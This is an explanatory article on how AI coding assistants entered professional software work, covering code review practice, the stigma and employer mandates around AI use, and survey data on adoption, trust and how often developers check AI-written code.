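# AI coding assistants in professional software work: how norms changed and how much human review remains

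## What is code review, and where do AI coding tools enter the work?

An AI coding assistant uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, to write or change software. Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub introduced in June 2021, brought such tools into mainstream use, and by 2026 the more capable ones could take a task in plain English and return a finished change. In code review, a much older practice, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before it joins the team's shared code. This is often the first time anyone but the author sees the work, so when a tool writes the code for the author, the question is who still reads it.

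According to Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection in 1976. In an inspection, a group met to go through a program line by line. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule, and many organisations moved to a lighter process in which the author posts the change in a shared tool and a colleague reads it and comments when there is time. In a published account of its own practice, Google calls review uncontroversial across the industry but "far from a universal practice". Some companies give the job to a few gatekeepers, and others let each team set its own rules.

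### One change, from request to release

Suppose customers of an online shop have to write to the support desk when they forget their passwords. A product manager asks for a password-reset form where customers enter an email address and receive a link to a page for choosing a new password. At this stage, the product manager can still drop the idea, and a senior engineer can object to the design. Google generally asks for a separate design review before anyone writes entirely new code, so that reviewers do not reopen the plan once someone has built it.

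A developer takes the task and starts writing on a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes affect nobody else. The change might be 150 lines long: the form, a function that creates the link, the text of the email and a few tests. Nobody else has seen the change yet, so only the developer can stop it at this stage.

The next step is the author check, in which the person submitting a change reads and tests it before proposing it. The developer goes through the diff (a display of the lines added and removed), fills in the form, tries an address that has no account, and clicks an old link to see whether it still works. Google's engineers argue that authors finish tests they would otherwise put off because they expect a reviewer to look at the change.

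The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the shared code, with a note on what changed and why. Automated checks run the tests, enforce formatting and scan for known kinds of security flaw. If the team has made a check compulsory, failing it can block the change without any human decision. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists this requirement among its optional settings.

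The next step is code review, in which a colleague reads the diff and comments on particular lines. A careful reviewer of this form might ask whether the link expires, whether the page reveals which email addresses have accounts, and why the developer wrote new code for sending email when the shop already had some. The first two questions concern security, and the third concerns design. The reviewer can approve the change or ask for more work, and this may take several rounds.

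A reviewer's power depends on how the team has set up its tools. On GitHub, a team can require a fixed number of approvals, or the approval of a "code owner", the person in charge of that part of the program. It can also have GitHub cancel an approval when someone adds code afterwards, so that the new code is reviewed too. Google requires three approvals: one from any engineer who finds the code correct and understandable, one from an owner of that part of the code, and one from someone with a company qualification in the programming language. A single reviewer often gives all three. An author who is an owner or has the language qualification can cover the corresponding approval, but another engineer must always give the first.

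Developers can sometimes bypass review requirements. GitHub's restrictions do not apply to administrators by default, and if a reviewer who has asked for changes is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. Microsoft's internal review tool did not prevent authors from submitting changes without approval, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018).

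Once the conditions are met, someone with permission to merge can add the pull request to the shared code or decline to. Deployment then puts the new version on the servers that customers use, though the people running the release can hold it back, for instance after testing it on a separate copy of the shop. If the form fails in use, the team reverts it with a second change that undoes the first. At Google, the teams harmed by a faulty change usually start the revert themselves. A revert takes seconds to create but still needs a review. It repairs only the code, so customers don't get back accounts that an attacker took over through a flaw in the form.

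Most code reviews are small and quick, at least at Google. Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of about 9 million changes made there from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, few enough to read in one sitting, and had one reviewer. The median review took under four hours. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing other people's changes. Google's review culture is unusually strict and the figures predate language models, so they are better treated as an example of review working well than as an industry average.

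### What review is for besides finding bugs

Programmers tend to give finding bugs as their main reason for reviewing code, but few of the review comments in a 2013 study at Microsoft concerned bugs. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers there, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. In a sample of 570 comments from real reviews, 29% concerned code improvement and only 14% concerned defects, which were mostly minor logic errors. Just five comments concerned security.

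Bacchelli and Bird traced the gap to understanding. Reviewers told them that the hardest part of the job was working out what a change was for, and spotting a deep defect takes far more of that understanding than suggesting a clearer name. (The counts describe what reviewers write about. They do not give the share of flaws that reviewers catch, which needs a different kind of study.)

One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim of code review there was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a review they had just received, only two said that the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result fits the Microsoft comments.

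After the password form is reviewed, two people know how the reset links work, which matters if the links break while the author is on holiday. By pointing to the existing email code, the reviewer also kept the shop from adding a second way to do the same job and taught the developer that the first existed. In Google's logs, Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. They hypothesized that the comments decline because developers retain what they learn from reviews.

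A Google engineer who approves a change vouches that the code does what its author claims and that someone else can understand it. A second person can then answer for the code. Managers at Microsoft wanted review partly so that nobody could change the product in secret.

What a team loses by handing review to a machine depends on these purposes. Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that full automation would look inevitable if review were only a search for defects, but that much of its value lies in shared knowledge, collective ownership and the training of junior engineers. The article appeared in the newsletter of DX, a company that sells measurements of developer productivity. The older studies support the argument, although most of the evidence for these wider benefits comes from what developers report, and nobody has measured them as directly as one can count comments.

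### Three forms of AI coding assistant

AI tools enter this sequence at the writing stage, and they come in three forms that leave the developer with quite different work.

Completion is the oldest form of AI coding assistance. The developer types the first line of the function that creates the reset link, and the tool suggests the rest in dimmed text. In VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, the developer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or Escape to dismiss it, and can also accept just the next word or line. The developer still decides which functions the form needs and in what order to write them. Some suggestions are a whole block long, so the developer may accept one without reading it closely. But the pieces are still small, and the developer has seen each one go in before the author check at the end.

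Chat assistants spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer describes the reset form in a sentence or two and receives code with an explanation. The developer then has to transfer everything into the project by hand, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes this generation of tools. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) places such tools low on a scale of autonomy, at a level where the human decides whether to copy each fragment across. For the password form, transferring the code means fitting it to the shop's own customer database, running it and fixing what breaks. This work gives the developer some familiarity with the code, but not necessarily much, because a developer can paste in a hundred lines, see the form work and move on.

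A coding agent carries out a whole programming task. If a developer asks for a password-reset form, the agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Current agents are far more capable than the early versions, which appeared in 2023 on models too weak to sustain this work. The best model at that time solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems.

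Some agents work inside the editor while the developer watches. GitHub's *Copilot ask, edit, and agent modes* describes an edit mode, which shows the developer every change before saving it, and an agent mode, which applies edits immediately and pauses only before commands that look risky. The developer can review the edits afterwards and keep or undo each one. However, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the list of edits omits changes the agent made by running terminal commands, so the developer has to look for those separately.

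Other agents work without the developer watching. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer can assign Copilot a task much as they would a colleague, and Copilot then does the work on GitHub's machines, including creating the branch and writing the notes that describe each step. Until March 2026, using this agent always meant opening a pull request, so a developer might first see the password form as a complete proposal. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced an alternative in which the agent leaves its work on a branch and the developer reads the full diff before deciding whether to propose it.

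*Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as shifting from driver to reviewer. It adds that the categories of tools are merging, since products that began with completion or chat now include agents. This makes survey answers harder to interpret, because "I use Copilot" once meant only accepting suggestions line by line but can now mean delegating a whole task.

### Author check or code review?

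When an agent writes the code, it is no longer clear who the author is. If a developer asks for the password form and then reads what the agent produced, that reading could count as an author's check or as a review of someone else's work. GitHub treats it as an author's check. Its *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a team requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards the total, and another reviewer has to approve it. This seems right, because the person who set the task shares its assumptions. If the request never mentioned that links should expire, that person may well not notice that they don't.

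The choice of whom to count as a reviewer also changes research results. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) reported that, in public GitHub projects, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to look at 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' work appeared to get more or less independent review than people's work depended on how the researchers classed that developer. If the developer counts as a reviewer, a change that one person requested, skimmed and merged is recorded as reviewed.

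Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count approvals from its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. Where a team turns it on, an approval in the record no longer proves that a second person read the code.

### What counts as a professional norm

A professional norm consists of what practitioners commonly do, what their colleagues approve of, and what written rules require. These often coincide, but they can differ, and did before AI. A reviewer who comments on the formatting and clicks "approve" satisfies a rule that every change needs one approval. Developers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that such reviews were common, and one called it embarrassing to find only formatting mistakes when there were real ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that about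 14% of merged human-written pull requests in their sample had no human review.

AI has opened new gaps between what people expect of code review and what the tools allow. Houck reports that developers do not want AI to merge changes on its own or take final accountability, but GitHub's settings now let an AI approval count. Microsoft tells VS Code users that they remain responsible for deciding which changes reach their code, but this guidance does not ensure that they read the diff.

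*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined the contribution guidelines of open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change. One project, picoclaw, requires contributors to state in every pull request which of three levels of AI involvement applies, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. Such disclosure rules are mainly meant to help reviewers decide what to verify. It is still unclear whether contributors follow them.

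## How did using AI to write code go from suspect to expected?

GitHub (2021) announced Copilot on 29 June as an "AI pair programmer" and offered a limited number of places in a technical preview. A year later, any developer could subscribe for $10 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022). By the middle of 2023, such tools had drawn four objections that have since fared quite differently: that they ignored software licences, that their answers were unreliable, that they exposed company secrets to outsiders, and that using them felt like cheating.

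### Licences, wrong answers and leaks

GitHub and OpenAI built Copilot on public code, much of it under open-source licences, which let anyone reuse the code on certain conditions, most often that copies carry the author's name and copyright notice. *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (Butterick, 2022) announced a class action on 3 November against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users. It listed eleven popular licences that require attribution. Software Freedom Conservancy's *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), published a day later, raised moral questions about software freedom as well as legal ones. The group had by then been working on the issues Copilot raised for 18 months.

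Almost four years later, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled on part of the case in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The judges upheld the dismissal of a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids stripping copyright notices from a work. They reasoned that Copilot removes nothing from an existing copy, because it produces a new work that never had a notice. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case. But the appeal did not decide the complaint's two claims for breach of contract. The licensing objection was therefore never fully resolved, and most developers took up the tools without waiting for that.

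The objection about quality led Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, to ban answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. The moderators wrote that its "average rate of getting correct answers" was too low, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The mistakes were also convincing, and users were posting them in large numbers. Members of the Python programming language's forum debated the same issue in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. One pointed out that it can take expert knowledge to tell whether such an answer is misleading, and another wanted a ban because ChatGPT "has no concept of correctness". The Stack Overflow ban may have deterred newcomers, since *Unraveling the Impact*, a study of its effects, found signs that fewer people made a first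 contribution to the site afterwards. The objection about accuracy weakens as models improve, and current models are far more accurate than the one these moderators faced.

Employers worried more about their code leaking. In late April 2023 Samsung Electronics told staff in its phone and home appliance division to stop using ChatGPT and similar tools (Kim, 2023, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). Engineers in another division had uploaded sensitive company information in three cases, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). One employee had reportedly pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared a whole meeting to get minutes of it. Fortune (2023) quoted a memo saying that offenders could be disciplined or even dismissed, though Samsung later described the ban as temporary. The bank JPMorgan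 had also restricted ChatGPT over compliance concerns, according to BusinessGhana's *AI is just someone else's computer*.

The Samsung engineers had evidently found ChatGPT useful enough to take the risk. Confidentiality was probably the easiest of the four objections to remove, because a company can run its own model or sign a contract that controls what the supplier does with the data. Jo noted that Samsung was reportedly already building in-house tools, including some for software development.

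### The feeling that it was cheating

Contracts and better models do not remove the suspicion that a person who used AI did not really do the work. Jessica Reif, a researcher at Duke University, became interested in the subject after employees at several organisations told her they hesitated to use AI because of how using it would look, not because of its output. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) tested that fear in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

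In the first experiment, 497 participants imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to say how they had done the task. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of an employee who had help from AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI user as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the others. Since the employee helped by a colleague was rated more favorably, the penalty was not simply for needing help.

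In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how the candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not either, while frequent users tended to prefer the daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as writing personalised emails. All the experiments used online participants, who were not recruited as programmers and who judged strangers on a few lines of text. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who know each other's work.

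Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found a similar penalty among people who write code for a living. They had 1,026 engineers assess a piece of Python code supposedly written by a colleague. Everyone saw identical code, but some read that the colleague had used AI. The engineers rated that colleague's competence 9% lower on average. As Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports the figures, the mean fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, while ratings of the code itself barely moved. (Some press coverage had it that the engineers rated the code 9% worse. They thought less of the person.)

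Using AI lowered women's ratings more than men's. The supposed author was a woman in half the cases, and her rating fell by 0.83 points, compared with 0.41 for a man. The penalty came from engineers who had never used the company's own AI assistant, and the researchers detected none from those who had. Men who had not used the assistant gave the largest penalty, taking 1.79 points off a woman's rating when she had used AI. Reif and colleagues, by contrast, found the same penalty whatever the employee's gender, age or occupation. The setting may explain the difference, since Acar and colleagues studied engineers at a single technology company, where reviewers rated women as less competent overall. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* suggests that the penalty might be uneven because observers interpret AI use by a member of a stereotyped group as a way of covering for incompetence.

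The lower competence ratings may be partly justified. Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, said in LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) that they were not unreasonable, because an engineer who used AI may not fully understand the code. Good code is also weaker evidence of its author's ability if a machine wrote much of it, so a reviewer can consistently rate the code the same and the author lower. But this does not explain why women's ratings fell twice as much as men's for the same code. The engineers credited women with a smaller share of AI-assisted work (35%, against 40% for men), but the gender gap in competence ratings remained after the researchers allowed for that.

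Stigma may also have slowed adoption at the same company. It had installed its AI assistant on every work device and promoted it for a year, but by the end of 2024 only 41% of its 28,698 engineers had tried it (43% of men and 31% of women). In a separate survey of 919 engineers there, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager had used the tool, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike a tool may also be more likely to think that using it will count against them. The average expected penalty was also low, below 2 on a 7-point scale for both men and women. Fear of judgement probably kept some engineers away, but it can hardly account for most of the 59% who never tried the assistant.

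### Whether the penalty has lasted

The best evidence since then comes from a Microsoft study, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In October and November 2025, 447 of the company's engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Each piece came with a note on whether the author had used AI and a label giving the author's rank, both assigned at random. Disclosed AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of the author's competence, and the margin of error rules out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues reported. However, the engineers rated identical code lower when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

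Butler and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since 97.8% of their participants used AI to write code. That fits the earlier finding that engineers who had used the company's assistant imposed no penalty. However, most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They also did not preregister the study or check whether participants had noticed the AI note, and reviewers who missed it could not have penalised anyone for using AI. Some clearly had noticed, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases where the note disclosed its use and 7 of 236 where it did not. The researchers kept the author's gender ambiguous, so it is unclear whether women still face a larger penalty.

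The stigma looks more durable outside software. In spring 2026 Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, asked 961 American office workers to judge an email summarising a business proposal. Those who learned the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. The stigma of laziness nearly vanished among participants who said their own team celebrated AI use, though something else about those teams may explain the difference. Still, nearly 80% of the 1,006 workers in a companion survey said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers.

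Developers can disclose their use of AI in the message attached to each saved change, or commit. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 commits from public GitHub projects and found that explicit credit to an AI tool rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025. Commits that credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments from other developers, but no hostility. Software settings may explain the rise as much as changed attitudes do, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds a credit line by default. Developers credited Claude explicitly in 80.5% of the relevant commits and Copilot in only 9.0%. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related phrases, so the sample excludes developers who didn't mention AI.

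Researchers disagree about whether employers should keep the "AI-generated" label. Phyliss Jia Gai, one of Acar's co-authors, said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that compulsory disclosure would lead some people to avoid AI and others to lie, and suggested removing the label. In the same article, Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research body, argued for transparency, at least for now. Removing the label protects authors from prejudice, but it also takes away information that reviewers could use to decide how closely to read.

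### Agents and vibe coding

The tools also changed, as more developers began using AI agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 annual survey, 31% of respondents used coding agents or other AI agents. *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 59% did when the company asked again in April 2026. The second survey was smaller and may have reached a different mix of people, so the size of the increase is approximate.

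In a post on X on 2 February 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for an extreme form of handing work to AI. He described telling the model what he wanted, accepting every change without reading the diff, and pasting error messages back in until they went away. He joked that one could "forget that the code even exists", but he had throwaway weekend projects in mind.

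The term soon lost that limit. When Stack Overflow asked developers about it a few months later, it defined the term as generating entire applications from prompts (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). Collins Dictionary, which made it the word of the year for 2025, used a still broader definition, under which almost any use of AI to help write code from plain-language instructions would qualify. Karpathy had used the term to mean prompting for code and not reading it, but these later definitions required only the prompting.

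A developer who generates a whole application and then checks every line is vibe coding by Stack Overflow's definition but not by Karpathy's. One who lets an agent make a small change to a payment system and merges it unread is vibe coding by Karpathy's definition but could truthfully answer no to Stack Overflow. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, nearly 72% of respondents said vibe coding was not part of their professional work, and another 5% rejected it emphatically. Those answers show that few professionals were generating whole applications, but they are little help in judging how much code went unread.

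### When employers began to require it

Companies had been encouraging staff to use AI for some time before Shopify, an e-commerce company, said it expected them to. On 7 April 2025 its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, published a memo telling staff that using AI well was now a basic expectation of everyone at the company, himself included. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work, and Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews.

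Microsoft then began encouraging managers to consider AI use when they assess an employee's performance, according to *The hidden cost of using AI at work*, TBS Graduates' summary of a Harvard Business Review article by Acar and colleagues. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went further. In August 2025 he described giving engineers until the end of the week to start using the company's AI coding tools, then firing some who had no good reason for not doing so. The next month he said AI was writing about 40% of Coinbase's code and he wanted that to exceed half by October. Little more than two years earlier, Samsung had threatened to dismiss people for using ChatGPT.

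A question about AI use in a performance review lets a manager consider whether someone used it sensibly. A target for the share of AI-written code is cruder, because it rewards generating code but gives no credit for reading it or for deciding that a change is better made by hand. Armstrong said Coinbase's engineers had to review and understand AI-written code, but the figure he published measured only the amount of it.

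### Better tools, managers or colleagues?

Better tools probably explain part of the reversal. Coding agents were barely usable in 2023, and they spread between 2025 and 2026, after the models had improved greatly. But employers began requiring AI use before its benefit was clear. In a 2025 study by the research group METR, reported by Fortune, 16 experienced developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They took longer with AI, though they had expected it to speed them up. The study was small and developers have since replaced the tools it tested, so it doesn't show how useful current agents are. It does suggest that in early 2025 both executives and developers were acting partly on what they expected of AI.

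Pressure from managers explains some of the change, since people at Coinbase lost their jobs over it. But by Stack Overflow's count, 62% of developers already used AI tools in 2024, a year before Lütke's memo, so most had started without an order of that kind. Gentler pressure does not seem to have achieved much. At one company, a year of promotion persuaded only 41% of engineers to try a tool already on their machines. Mandates probably did more to change what refusing meant than to create the first wave of users. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* also describes companies introducing AI after years of layoffs and expecting the remaining staff to do more. A developer in that position may feel that using AI is compulsory even without a written target.

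There is less direct evidence that developers copied one another. TBS Graduates reports that 96% of participants in an AI event at Pinterest were still using AI monthly afterwards, but people who join such an event are presumably interested already. The experiments on stigma provide better support. In three separate studies, people who used AI themselves penalised other users less, or not at all. If that pattern is causal, each new user makes adoption easier for others, since there is one fewer colleague to disapprove. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people respond to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, makes the related point that once AI is standard practice, an observer learns much less about someone from knowing that they use it. None of these studies followed a team over time to see whether one member's use led to another's, which a real test of imitation would need to do.

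The order of events suggests that capability, peer use and employer pressure worked in sequence. Most developers started using the tools because they found them useful or expected to. As use spread, the stigma weakened, at least in companies with many users, and employers then began to require what was already common. How much each factor contributed is unknown, because all three rose together and no study has separated their effects.

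### Developers who still refuse

Outright refusal to use AI has become rare in some places. In the study by Butler and colleagues, only 2.2% of Microsoft engineers said they never used AI to generate code, while 18.8% said they never used it for code review. Elsewhere, refusal of particular uses was still common in 2025, when 37.9% of all respondents to Stack Overflow's survey had no plans to use agents, although many of them used AI in other ways.

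Researchers who study adoption tend to treat such reluctance as a problem to solve. David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, objected to this in LeadDev's article on the competence penalty. He suggested that engineers may think the tool is not good enough or worry about rare but very damaging mistakes. They may also expect their skills to decay, fear for their livelihoods, or believe that automation will eventually end meaningful human oversight of the code.

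The worry about skills has some experimental support. In randomised trials, developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills that reviewers need. Some ways of using AI preserved learning, chiefly those in which the developer kept thinking the problem through, so the finding counts more against handing over the whole task than against using AI at all. Some people also still object to the tools on principle over licensing, and a court ruling about copyright notices gives them little reason to change their minds.

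The biggest change for these developers is in who has to justify themselves. Molly Sands, head of the research team at Atlassian, said in 2026 that people in the technology industry who use no AI at all now have to explain why. An engineer at a company with usage targets can still refuse to merge code that nobody has read, but refusing now takes time in a job where the employer may be tracking how much AI the engineer uses.

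## How much do developers rely on AI code, and how often do they say they check it?

By 2026, about nine in ten software developers were using AI at work, according to surveys with quite different samples. Results vary much more on how far developers trust the code and how often they check it, partly because the surveys word their questions differently, but more because they have different respondents. Several of the companies that run these surveys also sell tools for writing or reviewing code, so they have an interest in the results.

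### How many developers use AI

In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the survey asked in each of those years, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2025, Stack Overflow split the "yes" answer by how often people used them. Some accounts give 84% for 2025, but that figure includes people who only planned to use AI, as The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) explains. AlgeriaTech News' *The paradox defining the 2026 developer* presented the 84% as adoption.

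Stack Overflow finds its respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they are volunteers who tend to use the site. This has become more of a problem as AI has begun answering questions that developers used to take there. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited less for simple questions. Developers who have stopped visiting because an agent answers all their questions are less likely to see the survey, so the sample may now miss some of the heaviest AI users. Responses fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. Surveys about AI probably have the opposite bias. One such survey drew 7,258 web developers in 2026 and came with a warning that people who already use and care about AI were more likely to fill it in (reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

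Stack Overflow's 2026 figures are not fully comparable with those from earlier years. The survey now asks about using AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and has respondents tick the kinds they use. It also no longer asks whether they are developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead used respondents who said that creating code was a primary part of their job.

The most quoted result, from Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), is that 73% of those who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. This figure excludes people who don't use them. The same announcement reports that, among people who use some AI tool every day, 31% use AI for four hours or more a day, 24% for two to four hours, and 26% for one to two. Stack Overflow's results page, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), reports that "80% of respondents" use AI for at least an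 hour a day. That figure seems to come from the same answers, which would mean it covers only daily AI users, not everyone who took the survey.

Stack Overflow's smaller survey of April 2026 found lower daily use because it asked only about agents and counted non-users. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. The question covered any work, "development or otherwise". Half of the senior executives who answered used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. Some executives who set expectations about AI may therefore know it mainly from tasks other than programming.

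Other organisations put overall use at around 90%. JetBrains (2026), which sells code editors and AI tools for them, found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026, and that 74% had adopted one made for developers rather than a general chatbot. DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025 and also found 90% use. The measurement company DX found that 92.6% of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies used AI coding tools at least monthly. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports both the DORA and DX figures. All these organisations have something to sell, but they recruited people in different ways, and a shared commercial interest alone would not make their results so similar.

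A figure of 90% counts occasional completions together with whole delegated tasks, but DORA's questionnaire separates them. Respondents report how often in the last three months they have used AI for predictive text, in chat, for broad coordinated changes, and in an agent mode, which DORA's *Survey Questions* defines as AI working in the background and possibly making changes "without direct oversight". The answers about agent mode are the most relevant to human review, but articles about these surveys usually lead with the total.

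JetBrains' larger annual survey for 2026 found that 90% of developers used coding agents every week, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). In Stack Overflow's April survey, only 59% of respondents used agents at all. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since agents spread quickly during 2026, and JetBrains' respondents may be keener on new tools. Many ordinary editors also now include an agent, and some respondents may have counted simply using one. Until the two companies ask the same question, it is safer to say that most developers now use agents than to give a precise share.

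### What they use it for

Developers use AI for important software as well as experiments. In October 2025 Sonar, which makes the defect-scanning tool SonarQube, surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI in their jobs within the past year. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 88% said their team or company used AI for prototypes, 83% for non-critical internal software, 73% for customer-facing applications, and 58% for business-critical or mission-critical services. Because these answers describe whole teams or companies, one colleague's use would be enough for a "yes". They show that AI code had reached important systems, but not how much of it was there.

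Developers are more cautious about letting AI run production systems, the ones that serve real users, than about using it to write or debug code. Among AI users in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The preference for familiar areas is somewhat reassuring, because developers are better able to notice mistakes in code they know.

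Employers' records may understate how much developers use AI. Sonar found that 35% of developers used the ten most popular AI tools through personal accounts instead of employer-approved ones, and the share was 52% among ChatGPT users. A company that counts AI use from its licences will miss that work and have trouble enforcing any rule about checking it.

### Did trust really rise from 31% to 87%?

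Stack Overflow reported in October 2026 that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the two figures come from different questions. In 2025 respondents said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI output, and 46% distrusted it. In 2026 they chose the circumstances in which they would trust it. The 14,304 people who answered, fewer than half of all participants, divided as follows:

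| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The first four answers add up to 87.2%. A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong, and therefore reads every line, would probably have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 the same developer, with the same opinion, would naturally choose the first answer and be counted among those who trust AI. Much the same is true of a developer who would use AI code only where a mistake does no harm.

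The result reverses if trust is defined more strictly, as relying on AI for many tasks. Only the second and fourth answers then qualify, and they total 22.9%, below the 31% reported for 2025. Only 6.6% trust AI with important decisions. Stack Overflow's commentary describes the 48% as people who trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but the table lists those two conditions separately, and the respondents who limited AI to low-risk work are a different group, at 16.3%.

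Trust may well have risen anyway, but the surveys can't show by how much. Models improved a great deal between the two surveys, and 62% of respondents in 2026 viewed AI tools favorably. Daily use has also grown, and daily users were more trusting in 2025, when 49% of them trusted AI compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). That gap could arise because experience builds trust or because people who trust AI use it more.

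The starting figure is also uncertain. Stack Overflow now puts trust in 2025 at 31%, but other reports of the same survey give 33% or 29%, and AlgeriaTech News printed both of those in consecutive sentences without reconciling them. The figures most likely cover different groups. Stack Overflow often reports separate results for all respondents and for professional developers, and these can easily differ by a few points. The 31% may also be a mistake, since the same share *distrusted* AI in 2024, though this could be a coincidence. The four-point spread matters much less than the effect of rewriting the answers.

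The level of trust in DORA's 2025 results also depends heavily on which answers count as trust. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 24% of respondents trusted AI "a great deal" or "a lot", 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all", and the remaining 46% were in between. Counting the middle group as trusting would bring the total to 70%, compared with the roughly 31% that Stack Overflow found the same year.

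### How many say they always check

Sonar's survey is the main source for claims that developers do not check AI code. Respondents rated how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Of the 1,149 respondents, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral, and 14% disagreed.

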